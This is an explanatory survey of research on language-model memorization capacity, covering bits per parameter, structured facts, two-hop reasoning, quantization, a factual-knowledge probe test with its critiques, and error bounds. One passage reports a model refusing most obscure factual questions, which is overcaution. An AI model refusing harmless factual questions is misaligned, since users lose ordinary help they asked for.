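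Gu and colleagues suggest two remedies. A developer can train on a random subset of the factual documents, or add rewrites that state the same facts in fewer tokens. Either way, each remaining fact appears more often in the same amount of training. They report that both methods helped models memorize significantly more biographies, whether invented or taken from Wikipedia, without harming the models' general abilities.

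Adding true statements can also be counterproductive. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, trained models on a fixed set of arbitrary facts plus varying numbers of facts derived from them by rules. They counted the false alternatives to the arbitrary facts that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact. Small and medium-sized models generally did best with an intermediate share of derived facts, and larger models were less sensitive to the mixture.

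Developers can use the same relationships in reverse to help a model forget private information. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on a text's frequency relative to the size of the whole corpus, so models memorized a single appearance of a password more strongly when trained on the smaller corpus. Raw document counts like Kandpal and colleagues' are therefore hard to compare between models trained on different amounts of text. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early in training, so that more text comes after it and can overwrite it.

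## Testing how far structure shortens the list

Structured facts take fewer bits than the same number of arbitrary ones, so a model that uses the structure can store more facts. We can measure how many bits the structure could save by comparing the length of a plain list of the facts with the length of a description that uses the structure. Trained models don't necessarily save these bits, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

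### Looking for savings

A search for structure can start with four questions:

1. Are some values much more common than others? If so, the entropy is lower than the logarithm of the number of options, as with founding years.
2. Does one attribute help predict another? The saving is the drop in the second attribute's entropy once the first is known.
3. Do some facts follow exactly from others, as a weekday follows from a date? The list can leave them out.
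4. Does a rule hold for many of the facts? The list then needs only the rule and the exceptions.

The shorter description has to include everything its reader needs. Suppose half the graduates of each university in the invented biographies worked for one favorite employer, and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining 262. Recording a person's employer would take one bit to mark whether it is the favorite, plus another 8 bits if it is not, for an average of 5 bits instead of 8. But the reader also needs the list of 300 favorites, which takes about 2,400 bits. For a million people, the regularity saves 3 million bits, but for fewer than about 800 people, the list takes up more bits than the regularity saves.

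Anyone who tries many rules will also find some that fit by luck. By the counting argument for arbitrary facts, a description method chosen in advance shortens at most one random table in 2ˢ by s bits, so someone who tries 1,000 rules on random data may find one that saves about 10 bits. Adding the 10 bits needed to specify which of the 1,000 rules was used cancels that saving. A saving of 100 bits almost certainly reflects real structure in the data.

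Li looks for structure to keep it out of a test of memorized facts. The test excludes questions that can be answered by applying a rule, such as those about the systematic names of chemical elements. It also excludes machine learning researchers, because where they publish reveals their field.

### The capital is the largest city

Suppose a reader has a list of 50 cities for each of 195 countries, which gives each city's population but doesn't mark the capitals. A plain list of capitals then takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, per country and 1,101 bits in total.

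The rule "the capital is the largest city" can shorten this list. Roughly 40 of the 195 countries break it. Australia is a clear exception, since Melbourne has more than 5 million people and Canberra fewer than 500,000. Other cases depend on definitions. Bolivia, for example, may or may not fit, depending on whether we treat La Paz or Sucre as the capital and where we draw the city boundaries. With 40 exceptions, the description has these parts:

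| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule, as a short line of code | 100 |
| The number of exceptions | 8 |
| Which 40 of the 195 countries they are | 139 |
| Their capitals, each one of 49 remaining cities | 225 |
| Total | 472 |

The rule cuts the length by 57 percent, to 2.4 bits per country. Almost four-fifths of the remaining bits encode the exceptions. The exact number of exceptions matters little, since the total would be 393 bits with 30 exceptions and 545 with 50. The rule would still save space if it failed for 140 countries, because each of the other 55 would save 5.6 bits.

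Refining the rule saves much less. If half of the capitals that break the rule were their country's second-largest city, adding this to the rule would save 73 bits on the exceptions. Stating the refinement might take 50 bits, so the net saving would be about 20 bits.

The calculation assumes that the reader already knows which city is the largest. A reader who doesn't would need another 5.6 bits per country to record it, so the rule helps only if both facts are needed. Storing them separately takes 2,201 bits, while storing the largest cities plus the rule and its exceptions takes 1,573.

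At 2 bits per parameter, the 629 bits saved would fit in about 300 parameters. A rule has to cover far more than 195 facts to noticeably reduce the size of a language model.

### One stored fact, many answers

Facts that follow exactly from others offer larger savings. The year a bridge opened determines its age in any given year and the date of its centenary. Wang and colleagues model this with base facts that each have K equally likely values and determine the answers to c different questions through known one-to-one transformations.

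The storage needed per answerable question is then log₂ K / c bits. With ten possible values and ten questions per base fact, it falls from 3.32 bits to 0.33, so a memory with room for 48 base facts can answer 480 questions. Each base fact still takes 3.32 bits, and a learner that lacks it has to guess on all ten questions.

Wang and colleagues don't count the space needed to store the transformations. If the memory also had to hold ten arbitrary rearrangements of the ten values, they would take about 218 bits, regardless of the number of base facts. The structure would then save space only with eight or more base facts.

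The researchers also tested whether language models benefit from structure. They trained adapters on two versions of a set of invented facts. In one version, every question had its own random answer, and in the other, each base fact determined the answers to about ten questions. Guessing gives an error rate of 90 percent.

| Questions | Error with independent answers | Base facts in the structured version | Error in the structured version |
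|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.4% | 52 | 2.6% |
| 2,048 | 8.3% | 205 | 3.5% |
| 8,192 | 44.7% | 820 | 9.1% |
| 28,672 | 86.6% | 2,868 | 56.3% |

The structure clearly helped, but by less than a factor of ten. If only the number of base facts mattered, the structured version with 28,672 questions would be about as hard as 2,868 independent questions, for which interpolating between the measured points gives an error of about 17 percent. The actual error was 56 percent, about what we would expect from 11,600 independent questions. The structure reduced the load about 2.5-fold at this size and about fourfold at 8,192 questions. These factors are rough because they rest on four measurements, but they suggest that learning the transformations also took up memory or training time.

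### Symmetric and two-step facts

Basareh and colleagues used their search for the smallest model that recalls every fact to test two common kinds of structure. In their symmetric sets, each of three relations divides the entities into random pairs, so if Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is also Ann's. In their two-step sets, the third relation always results from following the first and then the second, as a person's maternal grandfather is their mother's father.

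We can calculate how much each structure could save. With 4,160 entities and three relations, every set has 12,480 facts. If the values are random, they take about 150,000 bits. The two-step set takes 100,000 bits, because a third of its facts follow from the rest. The symmetric set takes only 66,000. Storing each pair once instead of twice would bring the total down to 75,000 bits, and the rest of the saving comes because no entity belongs to two pairs in the same relation.

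The smallest model that recalled the 12,480 random facts had a width of 16. At the same number of bits per parameter, a width of about 11 would be enough for the two-step set and about 7 for the symmetric one.

With 360 or more facts, models needed less width to store either kind of structured set than to store random facts. Basareh and colleagues describe this gap as large and consistent, but they don't convert it into bits, so it remains unclear how much of the possible saving the models achieved.

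When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, all three kinds of set needed the same width. The structured sets needed less width only when the researchers also tuned weight decay and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. If an experiment shows no saving, the reason may therefore simply be poor training settings. A model trained with ordinary settings may also store derivable facts as though they were arbitrary.

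The way these models label entities internally may explain how they saved anything on two-step facts despite having only one layer. If the label for each mother begins with the label for her father, a model that has stored a person's mother can get the maternal grandfather from her label without another lookup. The measured widths don't show whether the models did this.

### When two steps need two copies

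A deeper model could look up the mother in its early layers and then her father in later ones. It may need a second copy of the same facts in those later layers, because the early layers have already run by the time it has the mother's name.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring information content in bits. They invented up to 250,000 people, each with 17 randomly chosen relations to other people, such as a mother and a boss, and four properties, such as an employer. They trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" and on one-step questions about every fact.

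A model could answer the two-step questions in three ways, which require very different amounts of memory. The table gives the bits for a set of 10,000 people, with the properties drawn from lists as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's:

| Method | Bits per person, including the name | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and use it for both steps | 304 | 1.5 million |
| Store each fact twice, once for each step | 570 | 2.9 million |
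| Store the answer to every two-step question separately | 4,558 | 23 million |

A second copy nearly doubles the memory needed, but two copies still take far less than storing every answer. Each person has 357 two-step questions, so the copies use about 1.5 bits per answer instead of 12.7.

Johnston and colleagues found that, at a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, the results fit two copies of the facts much better than either alternative. When the models wrote out the intermediate answer before the final one, the results pointed to a single copy. This makes sense because the model reads the name of Bob's mother back in at the first layer, where it can use the same stored facts again.

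They caution that the bit counts are not conclusive, because the counts depend on both the number of copies and the assumed capacity of 2 bits per parameter. In the same training setup, models that learned only one-step questions stored about 1.6 bits per parameter. If 1.6 bits were the true limit, the two-step results would imply about one and a half copies instead of two.

Questions withheld from training provide better evidence. If a model keeps separate copies of its facts for the two steps, it can use a fact as the first step only if training included a question that used it that way. Knowing the answer to "Who is Bob's mother?" would not be enough to answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Johnston and colleagues withheld questions in seven ways, and the results were consistent with two copies each time. However, they did not find the intermediate answers using probes, which are simple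 classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity.

Some very small models got stuck memorizing the answers to two-step questions one by one, the method that uses the most memory, although they would have performed better by combining facts. Training doesn't always produce the shorter description, even when memory is scarce.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Matching 1,000 people with 1,000 descriptions takes about 8,530 bits, and a reader can use the resulting list to find a person's description or the person a description fits. But language models that have learned "A is B" often fail to complete "B is" with A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in the title of their paper, *The Reversal Curse*.

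*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions, paired them at random, and trained models on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the researchers gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than any other.

Here the model fails to retrieve information it has stored. Anyone with a list of the 1,000 people could recover the missing name by asking the model about each person until the right description came up. The parameters therefore contain the pairing, even though the model can use it in only one direction.

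The failure also depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM reached about 80 percent accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama, which has a different training objective, scored 0 percent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forward and with the word order reversed, keeping chosen strings such as names intact. Given the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models with standard training.

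Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the second direction takes up extra parameters, but the symmetric sets of Basareh and colleagues give better evidence. Their models saw both directions of every pair in training and needed a smaller width than for the same number of random facts. This suggests that a model can use the same storage for both directions once it has learned both.

### Rules and facts in one budget

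A rule takes up memory too. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model W holds about its training set S into three parts:

I(W;S) = I(W;Θ) + I(W;B|Θ) + I(W;K|Z)

Each I is a mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Θ stands for the rules, B for the atomic facts, Z for all the true facts, and K for those that appeared in training. Atomic facts are those that the rules don't supply, so they correspond to the arbitrary facts discussed so far.

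Suppose that Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol. These two atomic facts, with the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother, imply the derived fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The first term measures the model's information about the rule, and the second measures its information about Alice, Bob and Carol beyond the rule. The third term, which Xu and colleagues call excess memorization, measures any information the model stores about whether the training text included the derived fact, which adds nothing to its information about the family.

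The three terms share the model's total memory. A model that learns the rule doesn't need space for any grandmother it can derive, but it must still store the fathers and mothers. If too much memory goes to rules and excess memorization, too little is left to distinguish true atomic facts from false ones.

Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in small transformers. They varied the number of rules (16, 256 or 6,400) but kept 24,704 atomic facts and the same number of derived facts in training. Each rule names one of at most 8,192 relations, which takes up to 13 bits, so the 16 rules take about 200 bits and the 6,400 rules up to 83,000. The atomic facts take up to 370,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model should need about 42,000 parameters to store the 6,400 rules.

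Models of equal size generally accepted more false alternatives to the atomic facts when they had 6,400 rules to learn than when they had 16 or 256. The problem was smaller in larger models. This could be because rules and facts compete for memory, but it could also come from how errors were counted. A false alternative counted as accepted if it scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact, which could be a derived fact. One badly predicted derived fact therefore lowers the threshold for every false alternative, even if the model has stored all the atomic facts as well as before.

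The equation has been proven, but the experiments support the competition only indirectly. Xu and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and say they did not measure the three terms.

### Linear maps and coordinates

Some orderly patterns inside trained models also look like compression. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a simple linear map can decode some relations. The map is a fixed grid of numbers. For the relation "capital", the same grid turns the model's internal representation of France into one for Paris, and its representation of Japan into one for Tokyo.

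One grid for all countries isn't necessarily a short rule for capitals. In a model with a width of 768, the grid has about 590,000 numbers, whereas pairing 195 countries with their capitals takes only about 1,200 bits. If we fit the grid to all the countries, it can store the individual pairs, as the associative memory of Nichani and colleagues does with random pairs.

A stricter test fits the grid to a few countries and tries it on the rest. If it works, the other capitals can't be stored in the grid. The representation of Japan must then already contain the information that picks out Tokyo, and the grid only extracts it. Ravfogel and colleagues' model also extracts values from each entity's row in the embedding table, although the facts it stores are random. A linear map therefore shows that a model stores facts in a convenient format, but that format may take as many bits as any other.

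Storing coordinates is more likely to shorten the list. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that a place's coordinates can be read from a model's internal activity. Locating a place on land to within a square 100 kilometers wide takes about 14 bits, so locating 1,000 places takes about 14,000 bits. Those coordinates determine all 499,500 distances between the places, which would take about 3.8 million bits to list separately to the nearest 100 kilometers.

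A model that calculated distances from coordinates would need far less memory than one that stored each distance. But being able to read the coordinates doesn't prove that the model calculates distances from them. The places may lie along a manifold, a smooth surface in the model's activity, but the model must still store each place's position on it.

Searching for the smallest model that can store the distances could show whether the coordinates save memory as well as being easy to read. One set of models would learn the real distances, and another would learn the same distances shuffled at random among the pairs of places. The coordinates save memory if the real distances fit into a much smaller model.

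## Testing whether smaller or newer models keep the same facts

Developers can make a model smaller or cheaper to run by rounding its parameters, using only some of them for each token, changing its design or training, or moving facts into a separate memory. Each method tests how much spare capacity the original model had.

### From 16 bits to 8 and 4

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their biography models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the parameters with a standard software package. At 8 bits per parameter the models kept almost everything, even those already full at 2 bits of facts per parameter. At 4 bits, capacity fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter. For the million invented people, this works out as follows:

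| Bits used to store each parameter | Bits of facts per parameter | Facts as a share of the file | Parameters needed | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 27 million | 55 MB |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 27 million | 27 MB |
| 4 | 0.7 | 17.5% | 78 million | 39 MB |

Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the file and loses almost no facts. Going down to 4 bits halves it again but loses about two-thirds of the facts, and enlarging the model to compensate would make the file bigger than at 8 bits. A 4-bit parameter could in principle hold 4 bits of information, so the loss comes from the rounding method and not from an information-theoretic limit. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding package, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

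When each parameter is stored in 8 bits, the facts take up 2 of them. The other 6 bits are also used, since otherwise 4 bits per parameter would have been enough. Some of them hold English sentence patterns, and others presumably give the calculation enough precision to pick out one fact from the noise of all the rest.

Released models seem to keep facts better after rounding. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *The Cost of Compression*, tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At 8 bits, the models recalled facts about as well as before. At 4 bits, every rounding method reduced accuracy, especially in the smaller of two related models. Accuracy tended to fall most for relations that a model already handled imperfectly, and it dropped notably for people's parents and athletes' positions, among others. The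 team calls the overall losses modest, and rounding occasionally improved recall.

This doesn't contradict the biography result. Allen-Zhu and Li measured models filled to capacity, with every fact equally common. A test of fairly well-known facts covers only a small part of what an 8-billion-parameter model has stored, and could easily miss greater losses among obscure facts.

An experiment in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) suggests that obscure facts do go first. It rounded the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs) but not the parameters. At 4 bits, each of four models failed 139 to 164 questions that it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered only 44 to 58 that it had previously failed. Models were far more likely to lose a question that few of the others could answer, and a model's own confidence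 in the right answer did not fully explain this. Because the parameters did not change, they contain as much as before, and running the model at full precision would bring the answers back. The paper describes the knowledge as removed, but the coarser calculation only fails to retrieve it.

There is less evidence about pruning, which deletes parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer from models that were near capacity. If each of the L layers stored a separate, equal share of the facts, the models would lose 1/L of them, but they could lose much more. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the stored facts to a safe with combination locks. They give no figures because they left the experiment out of the paper.

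### Using a few parameters at a time

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation instead of storage. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks one or two of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which used only 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token.

Capacity was lower in a mixture of experts than in an ordinary model, by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1.5 at 100. It would have been about eleven times lower if the model could store facts only in as many parameters as it uses at once. At 1,000 exposures, the model stored about 1.5 bits per parameter, or 17 per active parameter. Each parameter takes up only 16 bits, so the facts must be spread across experts that are mostly idle. Compared with an ordinary model that stores the same facts, a mixture of experts runs faster but takes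 up somewhat more memory.

Other design changes matter even less. At 1,000 exposures, the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs matched GPT-2 except in models with fewer than 10 million parameters, where they stored slightly less. Using a single table for input and output tokens removed most of that deficit in LLaMA models. One possible exception is OLMo-3, which may have stored well over 2 bits per parameter in experiments by Basareh and colleagues.

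### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li set out to test whether models released in 2026 store real facts more compactly than those released in 2023, which invented biographies can't show. The test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, is a set of 1,400 questions published in April 2026 and revised since.

The questions come in seven tiers of 200. One question in tier 1 asks for the capital of Norway, one in tier 5 asks for the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one in tier 7 asks for the country that contains Tadekho Hill, a mountain. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About four-fifths of its suggestions fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested, because a model can't write questions about facts it lacks. Most of the harder questions therefore come from Wikidata or records of computer scientists.

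Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that can answer it, and tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which removed about 15 percent of the candidates. A model's score is its accuracy averaged over the seven tiers.

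Across 93 open models, the score rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

score = 0.242 + 0.159·log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The R-squared is 0.910, which means that size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li runs the formula backwards. A score of 70 percent gives about 760 billion parameters, with a 90 percent band from 240 billion to 2.4 trillion, since the error is roughly threefold in either direction. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. Some misses were much larger. Nemotron-70B, with 70 billion parameters, scored like a model with 490 billion.

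The counting limit plays almost no part in these estimates. Li removed 89 ambiguous questions, and the remaining 1,311, at 9 bits each, take about 12,000 bits, which would fit in 6,000 parameters. The questions are informative only as a sample of the far larger body of facts that a model learns from similar text, and the estimates rely on the fitted line to extend beyond that sample.

The choice of questions also partly determines the slope of that line. By construction, the half-billion-parameter reference model answers only tier 1, while the trillion-parameter one answers tiers 1 to 5. Their scores should therefore be about 14 and 71 percent, which already implies a gain of 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. Li checked for circularity by leaving reference models out of the fit, but those models had still influenced which questions were chosen. However, the design did not force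 the other 88 models to fall so close to the line.

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do, with R-squared values of 0.67 and 0.41 respectively. This agrees with the biography experiments, but the R-squared values exaggerate the difference. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a published reply to the first version, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. They compared errors in predicting size instead and found a median error of a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters.

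### A reply, a revision and some refusals

The first version drew attention for estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran Li's code and found that one scoring choice accounted for much of this number. The code subtracted a point for each wrong answer and then, contrary to the paper's text, raised any negative tier score to zero. Small models guess a lot, so raising negative scores to zero helped them most and flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, the same gain in score corresponds to a larger gain in size.

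They removed this adjustment, along with 131 questions they judged ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion, with a band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They present this figure as a sign of how unstable the method is, not as the model's true size. Li replied that an AI agent had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review, and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revision has no penalty for wrong answers, and its estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a band from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

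Refusals also distort the estimates, because they count as wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model scored 51.1 percent and the older one 72.6 percent, so by the formula Sonnet 4 would be more than 20 times smaller. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds, though the refusals don't show how many of the facts those models still hold.

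A model's score can also rise without the model storing more facts. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17 points, although the average gain over 30 pairs of models was only about 2 points.

One reader of the reply asked about distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. If capacity depends on size, a distilled model should score about the same as any other sufficiently trained model of its size, because learning from a better model doesn't increase its capacity. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

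### Does factual recall follow the Densing Law?

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes that models are becoming more capable for their size. It defines a model's density as the size of a reference model that would get the same test scores, divided by the model's actual size. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference has a density of 2. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

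The number of arbitrary facts stored per parameter couldn't follow such a trend for long. A model that already stores 2 bits of facts in each 8-bit parameter could double that only twice more, which would take about seven months.

Li fitted the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to both size and release date. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the figure Li uses, models of a fixed size should gain 1.29 points a month, or about 15 points a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

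Li made a similar comparison with scores that developers had published on other tests:

| Test | Content | Open models | Gain per month at a fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Mostly obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
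| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

The flat trend has held up better than the size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with controls for vendor and model family, without the open reference models, without the versions that reason first, and with both ways of handling negative scores. Each time, the gain stayed within 0.004 a month of zero. Refusals could hide an improvement if newer models decline to answer more often, but they probably don't explain this result. The trend was flat both in the first version of the test, which scored a refusal above a wrong guess, and in the revision, which scores them equally.

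However, Li tested the facts against a very fast rate, a doubling every 3.5 months, which would mean a gain of more than a thousandfold in three years. Li illustrates the Densing Law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. That is a tenfold gain in about three years, or a doubling every 11 months. This slower rate predicts about 0.004 a month for facts, which the data only narrowly exclude. The top of the interval, 0.0033 a month, would still allow recall per parameter to double about every 14 months.

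The Densing Law may also be weaker than it looks. Sturb and LawrenceC object that it relies on a family of tiny in-house reference models and may partly reflect developers using more computation to train small models. They add that nobody intended the law to cover factual recall, so Li has refuted only an extension of it.

Li's explanation is that a model divides its parameters among facts, procedures and language, and that only the last two have become more efficient. Nobody has measured these shares, and the same parameters may well serve all three purposes. If procedures and language took up fewer parameters every year, a new model of the same size would also have more left for facts, and its recall should improve somewhat. If Li is right, either the freed share was small or developers did not train the models in a way that used it for the facts in this test.

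The floor also does not require a flat trend, because a training recipe that repeated obscure facts more often would improve recall without approaching the limit. Li's data suggest that the recipes of 2023 to 2026 did little of this, and a different recipe might do more.

### Moving facts into a separate memory

Some recent designs keep more of a model's knowledge in large stores, of which the main network uses only a small part at a time. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), from Apple, adds a bank of extra parameters to a small model. The bank can have four levels, with 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 blocks, and the model uses one block from each level at a time. If every block had a million parameters, the model would use only 4 million of the bank's about 70 billion parameters at once.

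The deepest blocks change only during training on text about their own narrow subjects, so they can keep rare facts that an ordinary model would overwrite. This uses memory better, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to store the facts. In every configuration, performance rose with the total size of the bank.

DeepSeek's Engram, introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), looks up short sequences of tokens. An ordinary model needs several layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, and an early layer may still represent only Wales, the country. Engram can fetch information about the phrase directly:

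1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters.
2. It puts the last few tokens through several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number.
3. It fetches the matching rows from large tables of learned numbers and joins them together.
4. It compares the result with the model's internal state and reduces its influence if the two disagree.

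*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* describes this as sparing the early layers the work of assembling the phrase. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the fetched rows have the most influence on fixed phrases and names that span several tokens. So the tables may hold a lot of information about what a name refers to, while facts such as Diana's birthdate could still be in the ordinary layers.

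The 48 tables in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) each have about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. Together they contain 196 billion parameters, which take up 196 gigabytes at 8 bits each. For each token, the model reads one row from every table, or about 12,000 numbers. Which rows it reads depends only on the text, so the program can fetch them in advance from the computer's ordinary memory, and the tables don't have to fit on the graphics processor. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping the tables in a shared pool of memory to lower the hardware cost.

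This makes stored knowledge cheaper to store and faster to use, but not smaller, because the counting limit applies to the tables and layers together. If the tables stored facts as densely as ordinary layers, they could hold about 390 billion bits. Their real capacity may differ because unrelated phrases can share a row.

*NGM* (2026) describes a memory of short token sequences that has no learned parameters of its own and builds its entries from the model's embedding table while the model runs. By the counting argument, this memory can't add arbitrary facts, so any gain on a test of such facts must come from better retrieval of what the model's parameters already contain.

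## What a model gets wrong when the facts exceed its memory

A model with too few bits to store all its facts must get some of those facts wrong. The number it gets wrong depends on how it divides its memory among them. Rejecting false claims also takes memory.

### Storing 96 facts in the space of 48

In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang and colleagues consider facts with ten equally likely answers, such as a random digit for each name on a list. A 160-bit memory can hold about 48 such facts. Suppose a model has to store 96 in the same space.

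Suppose a model must store 96 answers, each equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, and has only 1.67 bits per answer. If it shortens each answer separately, it has room for only three different records. It could then reproduce the digits 0, 1 and 2 but would get the other seven wrong, for an error rate of 70 percent. It could also store 48 answers exactly and guess the other 48. Nine out of ten guesses would be wrong, so the overall error rate would be 45 percent. If the model codes all 96 answers together optimally, the error rate can fall to about 26 percent.

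A smaller case helps explain why coding facts together works better. Suppose a model has one bit of memory for three yes-or-no facts. If it stores one answer and guesses the other two, it makes one mistake on average, an error rate of 33 percent. It can instead store the majority answer and give that answer to all three questions. It then makes no mistakes if the three answers agree, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, and one mistake otherwise, so the average error rate is 25 percent. Codes for longer lists can reduce the error rate to about 17 percent with the same third of a bit per fact.

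The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per fact that keep the error at or below a chosen level D. For K equally likely answers, it is

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D·log₂(K − 1)

where h(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. The formula holds up to D = 1 − 1/K, the error of pure guessing, which takes no memory at all.

We can derive it by counting. Each state of the memory produces one sheet of 96 answers. If 26 mistakes are acceptable, one sheet works for about 10⁴⁸ tables, because the 26 wrong places can be chosen in many ways and the right digit in each could be any of nine others. There are 10⁹⁶ possible tables, so covering them all takes nearly 10⁴⁸ sheets, and 160 bits are enough because they have about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ states. Allowing only 25 mistakes would take about 2 × 10⁴⁹ sheets, which is too many. In the formula, h(D) is the saving from not fixing which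 answers are wrong, and D·log₂(K − 1) is the saving from not fixing the right digits in those places.

The shared code makes the fewest errors when the model must answer every question, but nothing in it marks which answers are wrong. It gets about 71 right and 25 wrong, whereas a model that keeps 48 facts exactly could answer those and decline the rest, making no errors.

### Facts seen and facts never seen

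People also ask about facts that never appeared in training. If there are N possible questions and the model has seen the answers to M of them, Wang and colleagues prove that its error over all N questions is at least

(M/N)·δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)·(1 − 1/K)

B is the memory in bits, and δ(r), the inverse of the rate-distortion function, is the lowest error possible with r bits per fact. The first term covers facts the model has seen but stored poorly, and the second covers facts it has never seen.

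The proof bounds the error separately for seen and unseen questions. For the M seen questions, the model's replies can carry no more information about the answers than its memory does, which is at most B bits. Replies with an average error of D must carry at least M·R(D) bits, so D cannot be lower than δ(B/M). The unseen answers are independent of everything in the memory, so the model can only guess, and it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. Weighting the two errors by the share of seen and unseen questions gives the bound.

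With 5,000 possible questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits, Wang and colleagues calculate the following limits:

| Facts seen | Lowest error on seen facts | Lowest error on all questions | Error on all questions if 48 facts are kept exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 27.5% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 65.3% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| 2,000 | 78.7% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| 5,000 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 89.1% |

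As the model sees more facts, it has fewer bits for each and gets a larger share of them wrong. The total error still falls, because even a poorly stored fact is better than a blind guess, so an ideal learner never does worse overall by seeing more facts. *Cram Less to Fit More* found in experiments that a trained network can do worse. This is possible because training is not guaranteed to find codes as good as these.

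The bound assumes that the model needs no memory to identify which questions it has seen. Recording which 48 of 5,000 questions it can answer would take about 387 bits, more than twice as much as the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues give a stricter version of the bound that includes this memory, and a formula for a model that may decline to answer. If such a model answers only the 48 questions whose answers it has stored, its error on them is zero, but this again assumes that the list of those questions takes no memory.

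### Random digits in Qwen3

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction by teaching random digits to existing models. They trained adapters on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The adapters change a grid of parameters by adding the product of two thin grids to it. The rank is the width of the thin grids, so the number of new parameters grows in proportion to it. The table gives the share of the taught facts that the model got wrong:

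| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

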